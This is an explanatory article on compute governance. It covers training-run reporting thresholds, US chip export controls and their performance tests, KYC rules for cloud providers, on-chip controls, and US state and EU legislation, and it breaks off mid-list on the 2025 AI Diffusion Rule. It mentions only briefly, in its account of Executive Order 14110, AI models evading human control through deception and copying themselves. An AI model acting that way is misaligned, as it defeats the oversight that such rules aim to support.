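# Compute governance: one label, several policies, and who supports which

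## What compute is and the four instruments called compute governance

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute", short for computing power, refers to the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and to the work those chips can do. Most of the debate concerns four instruments. Reporting duties set what a company must disclose about large training runs, which use many chips at once. Export controls restrict who may buy the chips, and identity checks on cloud companies' customers restrict who may rent them. Some proposals go further and would build location checks or licences into the chips, setting conditions under which they work.

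### Chips, data centres and FLOP

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. The network receives an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and produces a guess. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess better, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Inference, or running the finished model, means applying the weights to a new input, such as a question someone types into a chatbot.

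Both jobs require huge numbers of multiplications and additions. AI chips do many of these at once, which makes them faster than ordinary processors. The most common AI chips, graphics processing units (GPUs), were originally designed for drawing images on screens. Developers run thousands of AI chips in data centres. The research group Epoch AI counts a cluster of nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and contain hardware specialised for AI. A few of the largest technology companies own such sites. Most other developers rent chips from a cloud company and use them over a network, which is known as remote access.

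A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over that data. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set one threshold for models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and another for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, a little under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of peak speed.

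Training one model takes vastly more compute than answering one question, but popular models answer so many questions that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites Amazon's cloud business, which once put inference at 90% of its own AI workload. The paper also notes that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. A regulator who waits until a model is finished will therefore struggle to find every copy, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on modest equipment and pass further copies on. Training at the frontier still takes thousands of chips in one system. This difference in the number of chips is the main reason for regulating development as well as use, and for doing it through hardware.

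### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, wrote the standard case for compute governance. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other two technical inputs to an AI model, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers produce it.

AI data centres can be detected because they are so large. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. By November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Outsiders can find and measure these sites from satellite images and building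 permits, even in countries that publish little. Epoch AI has estimated from outside that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But satellite images show little about the work inside a building. Many data centres mix AI with other computing, and a regulator needs the operator's records to learn which customer is training what.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can cut off other people's access, if necessary by unplugging the network cable, and capacity that one user is occupying is unavailable to anyone else. Access to published algorithms is harder to restrict. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

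Quantifying compute starts with counting chips and looking up their specifications. Analysts often convert different models into "H100 equivalents", where Epoch AI defines one unit as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. By that measure, the world's stock had reached about 20 million units in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Compute can be counted more accurately than research talent, but these figures are less precise than they look. The conversion relies on each chip's maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns that chips differ in their strengths. Estimates made from outside are also revised. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the figure for Horinger from 89,000 units to 81,000.

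A few companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain, so a rule that binds only those companies can reach most of the world's AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Epoch AI reports that chips designed by five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

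Supply concentration is the least secure of these properties because it depends on the market, which can change, while size, physical form and countability are features of the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases the case for governing compute on those three hardware properties alone and treats the concentration of chipmaking as an opportunity that is disappearing.

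### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three purposes of governing compute. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and on what scale. Allocation means changing who gets compute, either by providing it, as in a public computing programme for university researchers, or by withholding it, as in a ban on sales to a rival state. Enforcement means preventing or responding to breaches of a rule, through ordinary penalties or through the hardware itself.

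In 2024, Sastry and colleagues presented enforcement partly as a remedy for allocation, which is imprecise. A government that withholds chips has to decide beforehand which buyers are dangerous, and it will then deny chips to many harmless users in the same country. If a chip could block certain kinds of work, the government could allow the sale and prevent only the objectionable use. Sastry and colleagues called such hardware highly speculative, however, and warned that whoever controls it could abuse it.

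The purposes overlap in practice. Export controls count as allocation in their scheme, but a government that cuts off a buyer for breaking an earlier rule is using allocation to enforce that rule. The distinction is useful mainly because it makes advocates say what a rule is meant to do.

### The four instruments

A reporting rule requires a developer to tell the government about any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, called the reporting threshold. It does not restrict anyone's access to chips. The 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

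An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending an AI chip to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the licence requirement to five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores 16,000.

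Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a name borrowed from banking, require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records of them. The rules address a gap in export controls, since a firm that cannot buy a chip may still rent one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says this remote access is now one of the easiest ways for restricted firms to use controlled chips. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* supports such checks by noting that cloud companies already track each customer's compute use for billing.

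Controls built into chips come in two designs. Location verification confirms where a chip is after its sale, for instance by timing signals between the chip and trusted servers. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. With on-chip licensing, the chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator renews periodically, and if the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops.

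| Instrument | Who is bound | What is measured | When in a chip's life it applies | Watches, denies or enforces | Own developers or foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | AI developers | Total operations in a training run | During use, around a large run | Watches | Chiefly the country's own developers |
| Export controls | Chip sellers and later resellers | Chip performance, destination, end user | At shipment and resale; increasingly during use | Denies | Foreign buyers and users |
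| KYC rules for cloud companies | Cloud companies | Customer identity and amount rented | During use, whenever someone rents the chip | Watches; can lead to denial | Chiefly foreign customers in US rules so far |
| Location verification | Chip makers and owners | Where the chip is | After sale, throughout its working life | Watches | Chiefly foreign buyers in current proposals |
| On-chip licensing | Chip makers and owners | Whether the authorisation is valid | After sale, throughout its working life | Enforces | Foreign buyers in most proposals; could bind anyone |

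The instruments also differ in how ready they are to use. Ansari finds that cloud billing records could be used now and that KYC rules are feasible in the near term, but that chips that securely count their own operations still need research and development.

The last two columns already show much of the disagreement over compute governance. If someone fears that an American company will train a dangerous model in Texas, export controls do nothing about that directly, while a reporting rule at least gives the government notice. For someone worried about the Chinese military, export controls are the more useful of the two. The instruments also differ in whom they cover. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so duties on those developers leave most chips untouched, while duties on cloud companies and chip sellers reach many firms that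 will never build a frontier model.

Recent American rules have begun to combine the instruments. A BIS rule of January 2026 in the Federal Register makes KYC checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain licences to export chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a broader rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other listed places. The requirement can also apply when a data centre changes customers long after the chips arrived. The rule is formally an export control, but complying with it requires knowing who the data centre's customers are. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the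 overall change as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing the use of compute over time. People who supported export controls in 2022 as a limit on shipments won't necessarily support the newer kind.

### Different meanings of the label

Writers do not all mean the same thing by "compute governance". *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) defines it as "using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". This covers support for domestic industry, so a subsidy for a chip factory can qualify as well as a ban on exports. BlueDot Impact's introduction for newcomers, *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?*, describes policymakers who "exert control over the cutting-edge chips" behind frontier systems, which suggests restriction more than subsidy. Ansari sorts twenty hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring,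 verification and enforcement, with no category for allocation.

It is doubtful that even reporting thresholds belong in the group. Sastry and colleagues remark in a footnote that classifying a model by its training compute is separate from governing the hardware. A law can use a threshold of 10^26 operations just to identify which developers must file a safety report, much as a tax code uses turnover to identify large firms, without regulating chips. Heim and colleagues nonetheless count the American and European thresholds as examples of compute governance, and most of the later debate does the same.

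In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball calls export controls "an example of compute governance in practice". He applies the same label to on-chip mechanisms and a proposed government reserve of chips, and observes that these policies share only a focus on hardware. He thinks the export controls on China worked reasonably well, despite serious flaws and the risk that they backfire in the long run, but he concludes that "compute governance simply is not suitable" for governing American developers at home.

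We can't usefully say whether Ball is for or against compute governance without naming the instrument, and the same is true of its best-known advocates. Sastry and colleagues state that they "vary significantly in their views" about which of the mechanisms they describe, if any, would be desirable. Signing a general case for governing compute is therefore weak evidence that the signatory wants chips that switch themselves off, or even a duty to report training runs. Whether support for the label extends to a given instrument depends on what the instrument does, who champions it and who has accepted it when a particular rule was under consideration.

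## Making developers report large training runs

Reporting duties require less of AI developers than the other instruments do. Supporters think officials know too little about frontier AI to restrict it sensibly, and they want governments to learn about the training first. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in detail for using the amount of training compute to decide who must report.

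### Why supporters count operations

Developers release far more models than a regulator could examine, and only a few could do harm on a large scale. Ideally the regulator would pick out those few by their risk, or at least by what they can do. But testing a model's abilities takes skilled people and access to the model, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler accept training compute as a cruder measure because it is available earlier.

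A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. Companies already make this estimate because they have to budget for a large run, which ties up thousands of chips. A government can therefore ask for notice while there is still time to insist on measures such as better protection against theft of the weights.

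The amount of compute used in training is also easy to check. A cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design, which developers guard as trade secrets. The figure is hard to manipulate, too. If a law relied on test scores, a developer might get under the limit by making its model do badly on the test, without making it much less capable. Getting under a compute limit with the same training methods means training a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high enough threshold exempts startups and universities, so the law doesn't have to define a small company.

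Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually means fewer prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean greater abilities, and greater abilities usually mean more risk, but none of these links is exact. Whether compute thresholds still catch the most capable models is now in dispute. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it triggers should be. A company that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then decide which safeguards it needs. They would allow a few precautions from the start, provided that the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The European Union already treats large websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it poses to society, even though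 reaching that number doesn't in itself make it dangerous.

### What 10^26 operations takes

Most American rules set the line at 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real runs fall short of the peak, so suppose that the chips achieve 40% of it:

- 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second
- 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.42 × 10^19 operations per day
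- 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million H100-days

A company with 30,000 such chips would need about 98 days to complete the run. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the run would cost about $126 million. Their own estimate is $70 million, which implies much more efficient use of the chips or faster, lower-precision arithmetic. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments that come before the final run.

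Where a legislature sets the threshold strongly affects which developers must report. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, needs 3,000 chips for 98 days and costs about $13 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Even if nobody amends the law, a threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run of 10^26 operations would cost a tenth as much after seven years, and a threshold that once covered a few very large companies would cover many smaller ones.

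### Executive Order 14110

The United States first adopted a threshold of this kind in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

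A company cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will fit that description, so the order added numerical thresholds that would apply until the Secretary wrote better ones. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s would cross the biological threshold in about three days, for about $126,000. A university laboratory could afford such a run, so the argument that compute thresholds exempt small developers does not hold at that level.

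Companies above either line had to report three kinds of information:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself.

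Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models. A cluster counted as large if it was in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that maximum would take about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The 30,000-chip cluster in the example above would fall well below this threshold, so a company could have to report a model trained on it without having to report the cluster.

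The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, and this use of it drew legal objections. Other provisions dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission to train a model, and it set no safety standard for the finished model.

### The 2024 rule and the end of the order

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent rule that would make the reporting regular, printed in the Federal Register (2024).

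Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. It raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey.

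The six-month forecast mattered because a company could start and finish a training run between two quarterly reports. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just large enough to be reportable would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The government would have advance notice of such a run only if the company had already included it in its forecast.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one person's work at each. These figures support the claim that a compute threshold covers few companies and requires little work from them, at least in 2024, when BIS believed that the threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. However, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written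 for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds.

BIS gave different reasons from Heim and Koessler. The Defense Production Act lets the government study whether industry can supply the country's defence, so BIS justified the rule mainly on those grounds. It said that military suppliers would need advanced models, that the models had to be reliable and secure, and that the country had to prepare for enemies who used them. BIS even wanted to learn whether it should "stimulate development" of such models. Someone who wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster could therefore support the same reporting rule as someone who hoped to slow it down.

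BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the order's reporting programme ended. By then legislators elsewhere had taken up the idea of a compute threshold, and several used the same number.

### The threshold in state law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond reporting. Its last version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have needed a written safety plan before training began, and a way to shut the model down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the bill would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

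The bill's sponsors had changed its scope, and LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* examines two of the definitions they used. An early version also covered models that used less compute but could match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This would have closed a gap in coverage but made it harder for developers to know beforehand whether the law applied to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

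A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

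The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Their release reports must summarise these assessments. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of the risks from models they use internally.

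SB 53 gives the public more information than the federal order did, because the order's reports went only to the government. But it gives officials less warning, because a company does not have to tell the state when it begins a training run meant to exceed the compute threshold, even though beginning that run makes it a "frontier developer." Officials may learn of a powerful model from the internal-use summaries before its release, though only after it exists.

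California also counts more stages of training than Heim and Koessler recommend. They would measure only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage. Fine-tuning typically added about 1% in 2024, and they feared that measuring every adapted version would burden the many firms that modify other companies' models. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The difference matters more as developers spend a larger share of their compute on these later stages.

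By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Supporters claim both among the advantages of compute, so any replacement measure will have to match it on both.

New York's RAISE Act moved closer to California's law in 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amended text in March 2026. The amendment replaced the compute-based test for a "large frontier developer" with a revenue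 test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains, but compute still determines which models count as frontier models. Large developers must publish safety protocols, and CSIS gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

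### The European presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the level in most American rules. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the equipment it runs on.

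A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose such risks despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing them. Because officials can correct errors in either direction, the European threshold comes closer than the American ones to the first filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Copyright duties, by contrast, apply to general-purpose models of any size, since a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

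| Rule | Compute line | Further test | Earliest duty tied to a large model | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence data) | None | Report planned training | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | 10^26 | None | Notify BIS up to six months before a run | Proposed 2024, never final |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan before training | Vetoed September 2024 |
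| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later changes | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Publish a report by the time of release; large developers also report on internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue test for large developers | Publish safety protocols | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | Notify the Commission within two weeks | In force |

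### The federal bills of 2026

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, returned to the 10^26 threshold when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. All developers of such models would publish reports on them and notify the Commerce Department of critical incidents.

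The two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and submit to a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It welcomes the lowest tier's compute threshold, which has no revenue floor and so can cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. An earlier draft relied on revenue alone and would have exempted such a laboratory.

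The July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The compute threshold used in 2023 to determine who had to file a report would now also be used to determine whom the government could order to stop. Officials could raise the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as better algorithms achieve more with less compute, and to raise it as cheaper chips let firms that pose little danger reach it.

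In October, a draft bill written by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began to circulate in Congress with a threshold of 10^25. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A run of that size costs about $13 million, so his worry about startups is reasonable, though how much it should count depends on what a covered company would have to do. Safety advocates also attacked the draft, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

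By early December Congress had three proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as giving the government power to block dangerous models, but its comparison does not mention a compute threshold for any of them. The July FRONTIER text defined its scope by compute, but the revised version may not keep that threshold, and MONITOR and SAFE may not use one.

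MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the centre could cap training runs as well as learn about them. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

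## Keeping advanced chips from rival states

Since October 2022, the United States has limited which chips Chinese developers may buy, but Congress has not limited how much compute American developers may use. Many supporters of these export controls want to keep China behind in AI without slowing AI at home, and they think withholding chips is the best way to do it.

### The national-security case

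Supporters of keeping advanced chips from rival states point first to the military uses of AI. BIS warned in May 2025 that the chips could help a hostile state with military intelligence and with weapons such as hypersonic missiles, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Other supporters expect AI to shift the balance of power. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, describes a race with the Chinese Communist Party whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority".

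China has plenty of engineers and electricity, but it cannot yet make advanced chips in large numbers. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese factories therefore make their best chips on older machines, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. China will struggle to replace any chip that American firms refuse to sell it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, concluded in September 2022 that the United States should stop aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and instead keep as large a lead as possible. He called the policy a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of goods.

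Supporters usually conflate the aim of keeping American chips away from the Chinese armed forces with the aim of keeping China's total computing power well below America's. Sales restrictions suit the second aim better. To achieve the first, they would have to stop nearly every chip, because a few dozen chips can run a copy of a large model and an army could meet some of its needs with a tiny share of what Chinese companies buy. A lead in total computing power can survive some leakage, and even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now believes that smuggling occurs, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that Nvidia has also said the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but even if true, this answers only the military argument.

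The controls appeal to people who disagree about domestic AI policy. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the opening speeches at the hearing of 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, praised American innovators and risk takers and called AI a global race that the country must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She also said she had not met a single American, of either party, who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States.

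### The performance tests

BIS mainly uses two numbers to decide whether a chip is advanced enough to control. The first is TPP, or peak speed multiplied by bit length. Manufacturers quote speeds at several bit lengths, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. The second is performance density, TPP divided by the area of the processor's silicon in square millimetres.

Since October 2023 the strictest category has covered data-centre chips that meet either of these conditions:

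- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Nvidia's H200 is the chip at the centre of the 2026 dispute over sales to China. It has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, and so the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The processor measures 814 square millimetres:

- TPP: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- performance density: 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

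The H200's TPP is more than three times the first limit, so its density makes no difference. The density test is meant to stop a manufacturer from avoiding that limit by dividing a powerful processor into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H200's processor into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and the second condition would still apply. Nvidia would have to cut the processor into ten pieces to get each below 1,600, and the customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

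Lighter rules apply to a second category of somewhat weaker chips. These have either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

### Countries, owners and factories

A chip that meets the tests needs a licence only for some destinations. For each destination, BIS separately decides whether sellers need a licence (the licence requirement) and how officials should judge applications (the review policy). For most of the time since 2022, anyone selling such a chip to China has needed a licence, and officials have started from a presumption of refusal.

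The licence requirement covers China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as several dozen more, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. It also depends on ownership, so chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence whether the data centre is in Frankfurt or Shanghai. The five countries added in November 2026 were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considered likely routes for diverting chips to China. Morrison Foerster point out an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. An American cloud company can still receive H200s in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

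American export controls can also cover chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, for example, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the finished chip can be shipped from there to a customer in Singapore. BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law applies to certain goods made abroad if the manufacturer used specified American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. Every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule can cover AI chips made anywhere. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules for different countries, companies and goods. The one for AI chips now applies to shipments to any country.

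BIS has even applied this reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it advised that certain chips sold in China, such as Huawei's Ascend line, had very probably needed an American licence at some stage of design or production. Anyone who used one without authorisation risked fines or imprisonment, even if they bought it from a Chinese supplier.

A Chinese designer could also try to evade the controls by ordering a powerful chip from a foreign factory and describing it as a less powerful one. BIS requires factories to presume that an advanced chip belongs in the strictest category unless it comes from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Factories can overcome the presumption with evidence, but Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to do so.

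Some of the rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. Ignorance is a weak defence, because the legal definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. In July 2025 BIS imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter in the first settlement based on that wider definition, according to Morgan Lewis. A seller therefore takes a risk if it ships to a customer that won't name its parent company, or to a data centre without enough electricity to run the chips.

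### From a China ban to worldwide quotas

The first controls, in October 2022, used a different pair of tests. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the speed measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. The company lowered the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the arithmetic speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

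BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate test and adding one for performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement beyond the embargoed countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through neighbouring countries or foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits. The table applies both versions of the tests to four Nvidia chips, including some released after the 2022 version was replaced.

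| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 tests | October 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Outside | Strictest category |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled | Strictest category |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 22 | Controlled | Strictest category |

The H20 missed the second category by 32 points of TPP. Its arithmetic was slow, but it could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights. Neither number in the 2023 tests measured memory speed. BIS did restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China as a separate component in December 2024. Chinese chip designers need that memory for their own products.

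In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips across the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy almost without limit.
- Most other countries faced quotas.
- China and the other embargoed countries stayed under a policy of denial.

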